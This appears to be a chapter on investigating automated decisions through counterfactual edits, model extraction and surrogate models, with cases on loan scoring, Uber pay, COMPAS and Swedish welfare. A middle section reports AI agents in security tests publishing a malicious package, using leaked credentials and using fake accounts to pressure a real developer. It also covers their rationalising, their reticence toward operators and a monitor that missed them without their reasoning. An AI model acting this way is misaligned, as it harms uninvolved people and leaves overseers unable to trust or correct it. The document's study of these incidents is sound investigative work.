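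| zkLLM | A commitment to the weights, and a proof | Under 15 minutes to make a proof of under 200 kilobytes | 13 billion |

*DiFR* is probably the most practical of these for a lender willing to show its model to a court's expert, because the operator only has to log text and a seed. Zero-knowledge proofs suit a lender that will not show the model to anyone, but 15 minutes of computing is a lot for a routine decision. The proofs also work with whole numbers, so the lender has to convert the model's arithmetic first. If the model that served the applicant used ordinary rounded decimals, the converted version could produce a different decision when two options are nearly tied, and the lender would then have a valid proof of a decision it never made.

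## Changing the inputs to find what the decision depended on

Re-running an applicant's file unchanged can rule out chance, but it can't tell an investigator what in the file led to a refusal. A *counterfactual edit* can. The investigator changes one element of the recorded input, leaves the rest alone and runs the system again. The quantity to measure is the rate of the action with the edit minus the rate without it:

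effect = Pr(action | edited input) − Pr(action | original input).

A conventional scoring model needs to be run only once on each version of the application. The applicant with 571 points is no longer refused when her postcode is changed to one across the river, but she is still refused when her income is doubled. Those two runs are enough to contradict a letter that gives her income as the reason.

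A language model takes more work because its answer can vary between runs. Suppose it refuses her file 140 times in 200 with her own postcode, and 24 times in 200 with the other one. Changing the postcode cuts the refusal rate from 70 to 12 per cent, a fall of 58 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 50 to 66. This is an average over many runs, but she wants to know about the one that refused her. At most 12 of every 70 refusals with her own postcode would also have happened with the other, so there is at least an 83 per cent chance that the model would have approved her that day with the other postcode.

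The investigator should also try a change that ought to make no difference, such as giving the applicant a different postcode on her own side of the river. If this also changes the refusal rate, the model may be reacting to something other than which side she lives on.

### Where a "but for" test fails

Lawyers often ask whether harm would have happened but for some factor. A counterfactual edit tests this directly on an automated system by changing that factor in the input and checking whether the decision changes, though it fails in the same cases as the legal test.

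A second applicant would score 640 if he lived on the north bank and had never missed a payment. His south-bank postcode lowers his score by 53 points and a missed payment lowers it by 45.

| Edit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | Refuse |
| North-bank postcode | 595 | Refuse |
| No missed payment | 587 | Refuse |
| Both | 640 | Approve |

The applicant's postcode and poor payment record were each enough to have him refused, so changing only one of them does not change the decision. The textbook example is two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed asking instead whether a factor was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The postcode passes that test because it would have led to a refusal even if the payment record had been clean.

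In practice the investigator has to edit factors in combination, which soon requires many tests, since 20 features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. It helps to record the score as well as the decision. His score rose by 53 points when the postcode changed, but the decision was "refuse" both times, so an investigator who logged only the decision would have missed the effect. For a language model, the investigator can use the probability it gives to the word "refuse" as the score, if the software reports it.

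An edit can also create an unrealistic case. With her postcode changed to the north bank, the woman's file may still name a south-bank employer and a rent far too low for her new address. The mismatch won't affect a model that adds up points for each entry. But a language model might refuse her because the mismatch looks like fraud, and the investigator would then wrongly conclude that the postcode had made no difference. Changing the employer and the rent as well makes the file believable, but then the investigator can't tell which change mattered. Running both versions is usually worthwhile.

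### A claim about what an agent believed

The investigator cuts off an agent's transcript at a chosen point, changes something in what remains, and has the same model continue it many times. Researchers call this *resampling*. Unlike an unedited replay, it can show what the agent's next action depended on. Apart from the edit, everything before the cutoff stays fixed, including the agent's earlier actions, so the choice of cutoff point matters a lot.

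The most detailed public example concerns one of the security-test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, which involved its model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's simulated network. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real company's database. Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security firms checking new packages.

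In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this, describing Mythos 5 as "believing it was part of a simulation". Anthropic based the claim on the model's chain of thought, which regularly referred to the internet as simulated.

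In September Anthropic withdrew it. The company wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when the only evidence was Claude's own account of them. By then the company had run a series of tests, most of them counterfactual edits.

### Testing the claim

If the model attacked because it believed the situation was simulated, it should have had some reason for that belief, and evidence against the belief should have made the attack less likely.

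Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be real. In the original chain of thought, the model clearly read the evidence as real in only three places, about 1 per cent of its actions. It described 72 per cent of its actions as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27 per cent.

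Some of that gap may be reasonable, because the copies had not read the prompt saying there was no internet access, and nobody had asked the original model to classify anything. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated. If each realistic output is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven independent outputs are enough to make the real internet more likely (2⁷ = 128), and the model saw hundreds. The outputs weren't independent, because a good enough simulation would get them all right. But it would have had to imitate a large part of the internet, and the model never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

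The second prediction did worse. Anthropic added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details, and resampled from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but the rate at which it acted outside the test network stayed at about 45 per cent. When resampled from an earlier point, before it had done any harm, it acted outside the network in 74 to 89 per cent of runs, whichever way the researchers had slanted the evidence. In one run the model wrote that it was looking at the real index or a very complete simulation, and was proceeding regardless.

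The researchers then added a single line stating that the system was live on the public internet. The model did not publish the package by the original route in any run, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The July claim was partly right. Whether the target was real did affect the model's behaviour once the transcript left no doubt about it. But the edits rule out the more flattering account, that the model attacked because it had been misled and would have been more careful had it known of a serious risk. In nearly half of the runs, it kept going at a point where it usually admitted that the target might be real.

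### Where the editor puts the warning

The position of an edit can matter as much as its content. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the point of resampling.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs that stopped at once |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 per cent |
| 1 | 55 per cent |
| 2 | 45 per cent |
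| 3 | 40 per cent |
| No reminder | 0 per cent |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". Testing only the last position would have led an investigator to report that the model obeys stated limits, while testing only the earliest would have led them to report that it mostly ignores them.

Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model settled on the plan, it answered yes up to about 88 per cent of the time. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It rose to about 40 per cent after the software replaced the transcript with a summary, as it does when the text gets too long. The evidence that the systems were real only grew over this period, so something else in the text must have changed the answers.

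When the researchers also presented the question as a private note that no operator would read, admissions of possible harm rose from 13 per cent to 27 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when writing to people, though it says the effect is not large. Another possibility is that the word "private" prompts admissions, because models learn from people's private notes, where people tend to admit things. Either way, at least some of the answers can't have been straightforward reports of what the model had concluded. When the model admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it took the admission back 56 per cent of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

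### Incidents that looked alike and had different causes

In another of the July incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. The model acknowledged in its chain of thought that the website and its users were real. Anthropic resampled from this transcript with different pieces of information added.

| Added to the transcript | Only read data | Changed data, scanned or tried to get past a login | Total |
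|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9 per cent | 20.8 per cent | 69 per cent |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50 per cent | 16.7 per cent | 67 per cent |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 20.8 per cent | 2.1 per cent | 23 per cent |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |

Evidence that the company was real produced a drop of only two points, which makes sense because the model's earlier output had already described the company as real. Evidence that access was not permitted produced a drop of 46 points. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per version, which would give the two-point drop a 95 per cent interval of about −21 to +17 points, so a moderate effect can't be ruled out. The interval for the 46-point drop is well clear of zero.

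In another incident, an internal research model broke into a stranger's system, then recognised a real company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped. That reassuring outcome was unusual. When Anthropic resampled from the moment of recognition and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would have had roughly even odds of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

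The researchers also inserted sentences into this model's reasoning. The model backed off in every run when the sentence said the situation was real, and in none when it said the situation was simulated. A neutral sentence raised the rate of backing off from 5.5 per cent to 14 per cent. This control is easy to leave out, but it shows that inserting almost any sentence can change what the model does.

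One edit to this transcript suggested a cause outside the model's reasoning. The research model had lost its assigned target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours. The researchers changed the instructions to let it end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. In every run, it then ended the task within four turns of losing the target. So the attack probably would not have happened if the original instructions had given the model a way to stop, and it certainly would not have happened without the open connection. Several factors can pass a "but for" test at once, and the test provides no way to divide the blame between the people who built the exercise and the people who trained the model.

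### Reading the model's internal values

Anyone with the model's weights can run a transcript through it again and collect its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each word. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. A *natural language autoencoder* turns activations into a paragraph of English. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word, such as "perhaps", in a large body of text.

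Two analyses suggested that Mythos 5's confident statements left something out. In the first, signals for uncertainty words appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2 per cent in comparable text. The second covered 234 actions in which the reasoning explicitly referred to a simulation. For 44 of them, or 19 per cent, the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not raise that possibility.

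The 19 per cent figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can invent things, and its description comes from another model whose error rate matters. An investigator would want to know how often the tool reports "real" when a model is working in an ordinary simulation and has every reason to say so. A model may also have to represent the idea that something is real in order to argue that it is simulated.

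The tools also flagged 4 per cent of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisation, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this could be innocent, because the model may have been writing an argument for continuing, which the tool described accurately.

In a comparison for the research model, Anthropic found the rationalisation signal in 10 of 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on, and in none where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If the latter were the 15 remaining answers to the same question, the comparison is too small to settle much, because a signal with the same underlying rate would be absent from all 15 about half the time. Anthropic calls the activation evidence weakly suggestive, which seems about right.

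### Which evidence Anthropic trusts most

Although Anthropic had just retracted a claim based on written reasoning, it says that in practice it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure of resampling and activation readings, which depend heavily on the details of their setup and leave more room for interpretation.

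The neutral sentence shows that the caution about resampling is fair. An edited transcript is slightly artificial, and in longer continuations another model has to make up the tool results. Automated graders also classified most of the outputs, so Anthropic puts more weight on differences between conditions than on any single rate. Written reasoning is also useful because investigators can learn from it what to test. They would not have thought to add certificate details if the model had not kept writing about a simulation.

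But familiar evidence isn't necessarily accurate. Controlled studies with planted cues have found that models left out most of the causes that changed their answers, and Anthropic made its mistake in July despite being familiar with this kind of evidence. The monitor that would have missed the Mythos 5 incident shows the same danger. It flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions at first. The researchers then made a counterfactual edit to the monitor's input, deleting the chain of thought but leaving the tool calls and results, and it flagged about 50 per cent.

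The research model's transcript is evidence for including the reasoning, because the monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model had not mentioned in its reasoning the harm it had done. It makes sense to read the transcript both with and without the reasoning, and to examine closely any case where the reasoning changes the verdict.

### The British investigation

A second Mythos 5 incident gave outsiders a chance to try the same methods. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing models' hacking ability with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. It ran one challenge 122 times and reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and attributed 17 of them to Mythos 5. In the worst case,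 the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press the developer who maintained it to accept the code, but the developer never did.

AISI was more careful at first than Anthropic had been. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how much it had believed the scenario was fictional.

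AISI published its answer on 23 October, and a paper version followed in November. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started with a summary, taken just before the model submitted the code, that replaces a long transcript. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In one set of runs, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns with simulated tool results. In another, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

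After about four clarifications, the model's output described the attack as harmful and out of scope more than half the time, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16 clarifications in place, it continued attacking in all 25 runs, so the true rate is very likely above 89 per cent. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they compared, but its size depended on the question. When they asked whether continuing would harm a real person, most models said yes and many attacked anyway. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

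The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. Nine in ten of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project. Many human developers keep such a file, so it is about as likely with a real maintainer as with a simulated one and isn't evidence for either. The researchers listed 15 bad arguments like this, all in favour of the maintainer being simulated, and call the pattern "motivated reasoning". However, they compiled the list from the model's answers knowing that the maintainer was real. They may have missed bad arguments for that conclusion, because people are less likely to notice a poor argument when its conclusion is true.

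### How far the two investigations agree

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's findings on the same incident. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of re-runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

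Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when Anthropic edited the model's notes to add a warning, before the attack began, that its actions could harm real people, the attack rate fell from 83 per cent to 13. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in 2 per cent of re-runs, and adding explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers raised that to only 5 per cent.

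Timing probably explains why the early warning had an effect when AISI's 16 clarifications had none. AISI made its edits when the model had already chosen its target and was about to submit the code, so its runs are comparable to Anthropic's late ones, where evidence also did very little. The wording differed too. Anthropic's warning dealt with harm, while most of AISI's additions were facts about the maintainer from which the model would have had to infer the harm.

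The agreement deserves some weight, though less than two wholly separate investigations would. Järviniemi and colleagues say they worked closely with Anthropic and shared findings, and they used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to classify the results. Both organisations also had something to protect, since Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had designed the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that some of AISI's challenges mistakenly prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. Edits to the model's summary can't show how much that mistake contributed. METR, the non-profit that studied OpenAI's incident, is reviewing the transcripts separately.

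### Why newer models behaved better

Both organisations found that newer Claude models attacked much less often, but they disagree about why. Their disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to learn about a past decision by simulating the situation.

In September Anthropic ran models through artificial exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributes some of the difference to training. It had left out of Mythos 5's training a set of tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed, partly because it feared they made models lazy, and now regards that as a mistake. To test this explanation, it trained a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training with more of these tasks. The copy averaged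 about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 per cent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their *alignment*, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, since the newer models may have behaved better because they recognised the test.

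Anthropic's retraining experiment is the best evidence that training made a difference, because the researchers changed the training and kept the starting point fixed. But it doesn't resolve AISI's objection, because they measured the improvement in simulated scenarios, and the extra training could have made the model better at recognizing simulations.

Resampling from the real incidents partly avoids the problem of simulated tool results revealing that a scenario is a test. Anthropic gave newer models the transcript of the PyPI incident and let them take only one turn, so they responded before any simulated tool result had entered the text. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 23 per cent for Mythos 5. On the research model's transcript, however, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. The models were also continuing a history written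 by another model, which may itself look suspicious. A more direct test would be to remove the clues that a scenario is a test, one at a time, and see whether the newer models' attack rates rise.

Another weakness of simulated replications is that the model may correctly state that its surroundings are fake. In Anthropic's exercises, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped on the real internet, or the claim might be an excuse, as it was when Mythos 5 made it on the real internet. In 89 per cent of AISI's simulated runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main comparison based on the real incident.

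The rates also depend heavily on how researchers build the scenario and what they count. Opus 5 did serious harm in 31 per cent of Anthropic's runs and attempted delivery in 1 per cent of AISI's. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure is the probability that Opus 5 would have attacked in the July incidents. The transcript is a better starting point for a question about one past run, and simulated scenarios are more useful for learning whether other models, or the same model in other tasks, would act similarly.

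## Inferring the decision rule from inputs and outputs alone

The tests in the last two sections require the system or a copy of it. A refused applicant or a consumer group often has neither the model nor the logs. They may still be able to collect many decisions, along with details of the people concerned, and look for a rule that would have produced those decisions.

### Solving for a simple scoring model

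If a lender reports the raw score and its model simply adds up points, a tester can work out the rule exactly. Suppose the model has *d* inputs and computes

score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d,

where *b* is a starting number and each weight *w* is the number of points that one unit of an input adds. There are *d* + 1 unknown numbers, and each application the tester submits gives one equation. So *d* + 1 applications are enough, as long as none of them merely repeats information from the others.

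Suppose the loan model has only three inputs: income, missed payments and postcode. Four applications fix it.

| Application | Score | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own file | 571 | Starting point |
| Income doubled | 588 | Extra income equal to hers adds 17 points |
| One missed payment added | 526 | A missed payment costs 45 points |
| North-bank postcode | 624 | The postcode adds 53 points |

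The tester can now predict any score. With all three changes at once, the applicant should get 596, just short of the 600 she needs. Submitting that file is a useful check, because any other score would mean the model isn't a simple sum. If the tester had always changed income and postcode together, they would know only that the two changes add 70 points in total.

Many models return a probability instead of a score. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) gives the equations for logistic regression, a common model of this type. The tester converts each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is again a simple sum, so *d* + 1 applications are still enough. Neural networks are much harder to copy. The same paper cites an attack that needed an average of 54,100 queries to perfectly copy one with only 20 internal units.

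A lender that answers only yes or no reveals much less than one that reports scores. The tester has to find files exactly on the borderline, for example by adjusting the income until a refusal turns into an approval. If the tester halves the remaining range each time, finding the borderline income to the nearest 100 in a range of 100,000 takes about ten applications. Each borderline file gives one equation, so a model with 20 inputs needs 20 such files, or about 200 applications, compared with 21 applications if the lender reports scores. Even then, the tester learns only the relative sizes of the weights, because doubling every number in the formula, including the pass mark, would not change any decision.

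*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) treats these methods as a threat to companies that sell access to models and demonstrates them on services run by Amazon and BigML. It describes giving out less information as the most obvious defence. A lender that used this defence would also make its decisions harder for outsiders to check.

### Fitting a surrogate to past decisions

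Outsiders can rarely submit hundreds of loan applications, and many systems are too complicated to solve. Investigators then usually fit a surrogate, the kind of simplified imitation that LIME builds around one applicant, to decisions the system has already made:

1. They collect decisions, with as many of the inputs as they can get.
2. They set some cases aside, perhaps a fifth, and fit a simple model, such as a short decision tree, to the rest.
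3. They measure how often the surrogate agrees with the system on the cases they set aside. Researchers call this its *fidelity*.
4. They read the surrogate to see which inputs it uses and where its thresholds lie.

Collecting decisions from volunteers can bias the inferred rule. Suppose a lender refuses 30 per cent of applicants on both banks of a river, and investigators ask applicants to donate their decision letters. A campaign on the south bank persuades 20 per cent of refused applicants there to donate, while everyone else donates at a rate of 5 per cent. For every 1,000 applicants on each bank, the investigators receive 60 refusals and 35 approvals from the south, and 15 refusals and 35 approvals from the north. The refusal rate therefore appears to be 63 per cent in the south and 30 per cent in the north, although the lender refuses the same share of applicants on both banks.

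Differences in who donates data do more harm when the decision itself affects who volunteers. If young people were simply more willing to donate than old people, investigators could still compare applicants of the same age.

The lender may also change its model while the letters are coming in. A surrogate fitted to a whole year of letters could then combine two rules into one that no applicant ever faced. One precaution is to fit a separate surrogate to each period and test it on letters from the next.

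### Wrong about one person

A surrogate can agree with the lender 95 per cent of the time and still be nearly useless for a particular applicant. Suppose investigators test the surrogate on 1,000 cases, and the refused woman belongs to a group of 100 people with short credit histories.

| Group | Cases | Surrogate agrees with lender | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 100 | 60 | 60 per cent |
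| Everyone else | 900 | 890 | 98.9 per cent |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95 per cent |

For people like her, the surrogate predicts the lender's decisions little better than a coin toss, so its thresholds are a poor guide to why the lender refused her. The overall agreement rate can also be high when the surrogate has learned nothing. If the lender approves 90 per cent of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody will agree with it 90 per cent of the time.

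One remedy is to measure agreement among people who resemble her, but the estimate becomes less precise as the group shrinks. An agreement rate of 60 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 50 to 69 per cent when it comes from 100 cases, and about 36 to 81 per cent when it comes from 20.

A surrogate can match every one of the lender's decisions without using the lender's rule. Suppose nearly everyone on the south bank pays a low rent. One surrogate bases refusals on postcode and another on rent, and both match the lender's decisions equally well. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. The data fit several rules, and more data of the same kind won't help to choose between them. The investigators need people who break the pattern, such as south-bank tenants with high rents, and the collection may include only two or three of them.

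### Uber's pay algorithm

Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance, and kept a fixed share of the fare, most recently 25 per cent. In February 2023 it began introducing *dynamic pricing*, in which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber also removed fares from drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

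For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues got the fares through the legal right of access. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers and requests data on their behalf. Through it, 258 drivers donated records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, with nothing to link a trip to its payment. The researchers matched trips to payments by timestamp, then compared each payment with the fare. They found that the field labelled "original fare" apparently stopped containing the passenger's fare in February 2022 and contained it again a year later. They confirmed the field's meaning with drivers and customers, and excluded that year from their commission figures. If they had trusted the label, they would have miscalculated Uber's commission for the whole year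 before dynamic pricing.

After Uber introduced dynamic pricing, its average share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, but its median share rose to 29 per cent, and on some trips it kept more than half. This can happen if, for example, Uber keeps 29 per cent of the fare on nine trips and loses 11 per cent on the tenth. Its share tended to be higher on more expensive trips. Drivers' average hourly pay, counting waiting time and adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Of 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more.

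Uber told the BBC that some of the claims were "totally false" and that it did not recognise the figures (BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said the percentage it kept, averaged over a week, had been stable for several years. Uber also said that UK drivers earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before (TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025).

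Uber's point about its average share is compatible with the study, which also found a stable average. The £1 billion total doesn't disprove the claim about hourly pay, because more drivers may have shared the money over more hours.

The sample is more open to criticism. It included only about 0.25 per cent of Uber's 100,000 UK drivers, and people who sign up with a campaign group may have had more trouble with the company than most. This makes the hourly averages less certain. But a fixed 25 per cent commission would appear in any driver's records, so even a skewed sample can establish that Uber no longer charges one. Binns and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from other changes at the time, such as growth in the number of drivers.

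They also fitted a surrogate, a regression that predicted the pay for a trip from more than 60 variables, including distance, duration and time of day. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| Trips used to fit the regression | R² on trips in 2023 | R² on trips in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Same year | 0.858 | 0.891 |
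| 2023 | – | 0.886 |
| 2022 | −54.023 | −0.219 |
| 2021 | −20.144 | 0.434 |
| 2017 | 0.787 | 0.828 |

Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers had learned before dynamic pricing no longer helped them predict their pay. Their results don't support this very well. A regression fitted to trips from 2017 predicted pay in 2023 and 2024 fairly accurately, which is hard to explain if the new rule had made old patterns useless. An R² of −54 means the squared errors were 55 times as large as those from guessing the average. That looks more like a faulty regression, perhaps because a variable changed meaning, than a sign that drivers' experience was out of date.

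The same-year figures are more informative. After the change, the surrogate did about as well as it had in 2019, when its R² was 0.871, so a trip's recorded features still accounted for most of the variation in pay. But the figures don't give Uber's formula. Uber also uses undisclosed factors, and when two similar trips paid differently, the researchers could not tell which of those factors was responsible.

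### COMPAS and age

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published scores from Broward County, Florida, produced by COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending. ProPublica argued that black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) replied that ProPublica's assumption about how the score depends on age was wrong.

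The vendor, Northpointe, had published a guide for practitioners that gave the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, their age at first arrest, and several *subscales* built from a questionnaire. Northpointe kept the weights secret, and the researchers lacked many of the questionnaire answers, including all those about work, education and drug use.

Looking only at the lowest score at each age got round the problem of missing answers. Someone first arrested at their current age, with no other risk factors, should have the lowest possible score for that age. If the formula was right, those lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. Everyone else's missing answers would not matter, because they could only raise scores.

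The general score fell more slowly at older ages. In the preprint, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) estimated that it fell by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 a year after that. Ageing from 20 to 30 therefore lowered the score by 0.56, while ageing from 55 to 65 lowered it by 0.21.

This method handles unobserved inputs better than an ordinary regression, where the estimated effect of age would include the effect of any missing answers that vary with age. But it requires that, at most ages, the data include at least one person with no other risk factors, and the researchers could check this only on the subscales they had data for. They wrote that only the designers of COMPAS could verify their hypotheses.

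They then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the rest of the score, with and without the defendant's race. Their best model had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it. For every model that used race, they found one almost as accurate that didn't. They inferred that COMPAS depended at most weakly on race once age and criminal history were accounted for. A more cautious reading is that this dependence can't be determined from the data, since the missing answers about work and education may well be correlated with race.

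Two Northpointe employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the guide gave an informal description and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote this and take it to mean that the formula may indeed depend nonlinearly on age. That interpretation seems fair, although Jackson and Mendoza don't say so.

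Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, Rudin and colleagues found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. This casts doubt on their earlier finding that the general score seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history.

The vendor, by then renamed equivant, had corrected another common belief in 2018. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* states that most of the 137 items on the questionnaire assess a defendant's needs and do not affect the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later put the number of items used in the violence score at 26 or fewer.

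The scores date from 2013 and 2014, so the curve describes COMPAS as one county used it then. In 2020 Rudin and colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to make the model public under a patent.

### A Swedish welfare model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which parents to investigate over claims for days off work with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, began asking about the agency's risk-scoring systems in October 2021, and the agency refused its requests for three years. The agency's supervisor eventually gave the journalists a dataset that the agency had refused to release.

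The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were a random sample. The random sample made the analysis possible because it let the journalists estimate who applied for the benefit and how often each group made mistakes, and compare the model's choices with those estimates.

Results published in November 2024 showed that women were more than 1.5 times as likely as men to be picked, although women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men. Among about 978,000 applicants, roughly 6 women in 1,000 and 4 men in 1,000 were picked. Among applicants who had made no mistakes, women were more than 1.7 times as likely as men to be picked. People with a foreign background were close to 2.5 times as likely to be picked as people with a Swedish background.

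The journalists drew all these findings from the model's outputs, without its code or a list of its inputs, so they could not say why it picked more women. They also could not join the data, which came as five separate breakdowns by characteristics such as sex and income. If women who apply earn less than men on average, a model that used income but not sex would still pick more women. The journalists could not tell such a model apart from one that used sex directly.

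The agency did not dispute the analysis but argued that selection is not a disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. The Swedish data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency said it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI rules. The authority closed the case that November because the model was no longer in use, which left the cause of the disparities unexplained.

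More recent welfare investigations have relied mainly on files. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports analysed Smart Check, a model Amsterdam had built to detect welfare fraud. Pulitzer Center says the city had disclosed several versions of the model and data on how it evaluated real applicants. In France, the family-benefits agency CNAF released the source code of its current model on 15 January 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net. The group was then challenging the agency's scoring in France's highest administrative court. It had also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, by the group's account, acknowledged discriminatory effects.

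Investigators who have a model's files still need data on its results. In its earlier Dutch and French investigations, Lighthouse Reports had code it could run, but it never learned whether the people the models flagged had done anything wrong. It could therefore test how the models scored people but not how often the models were wrong.

### How to state the uncertainty

Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that investigators have no principled way to express how uncertain a finding is when it rests on a surrogate. The usual statistical methods address only part of this uncertainty. Lighthouse Reports, for example, resampled the Swedish data 10,000 times to check that the differences between groups were not due to chance, but resampling can't make up for an input that nobody collected or show whether the agency changed its model after 2017.

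A partial solution is to report the range of answers from all the surrogates that fit about equally well. Rudin and colleagues mention that Fisher and others looked at all the models that closely approximate COMPAS and found those that depended most and least on race.

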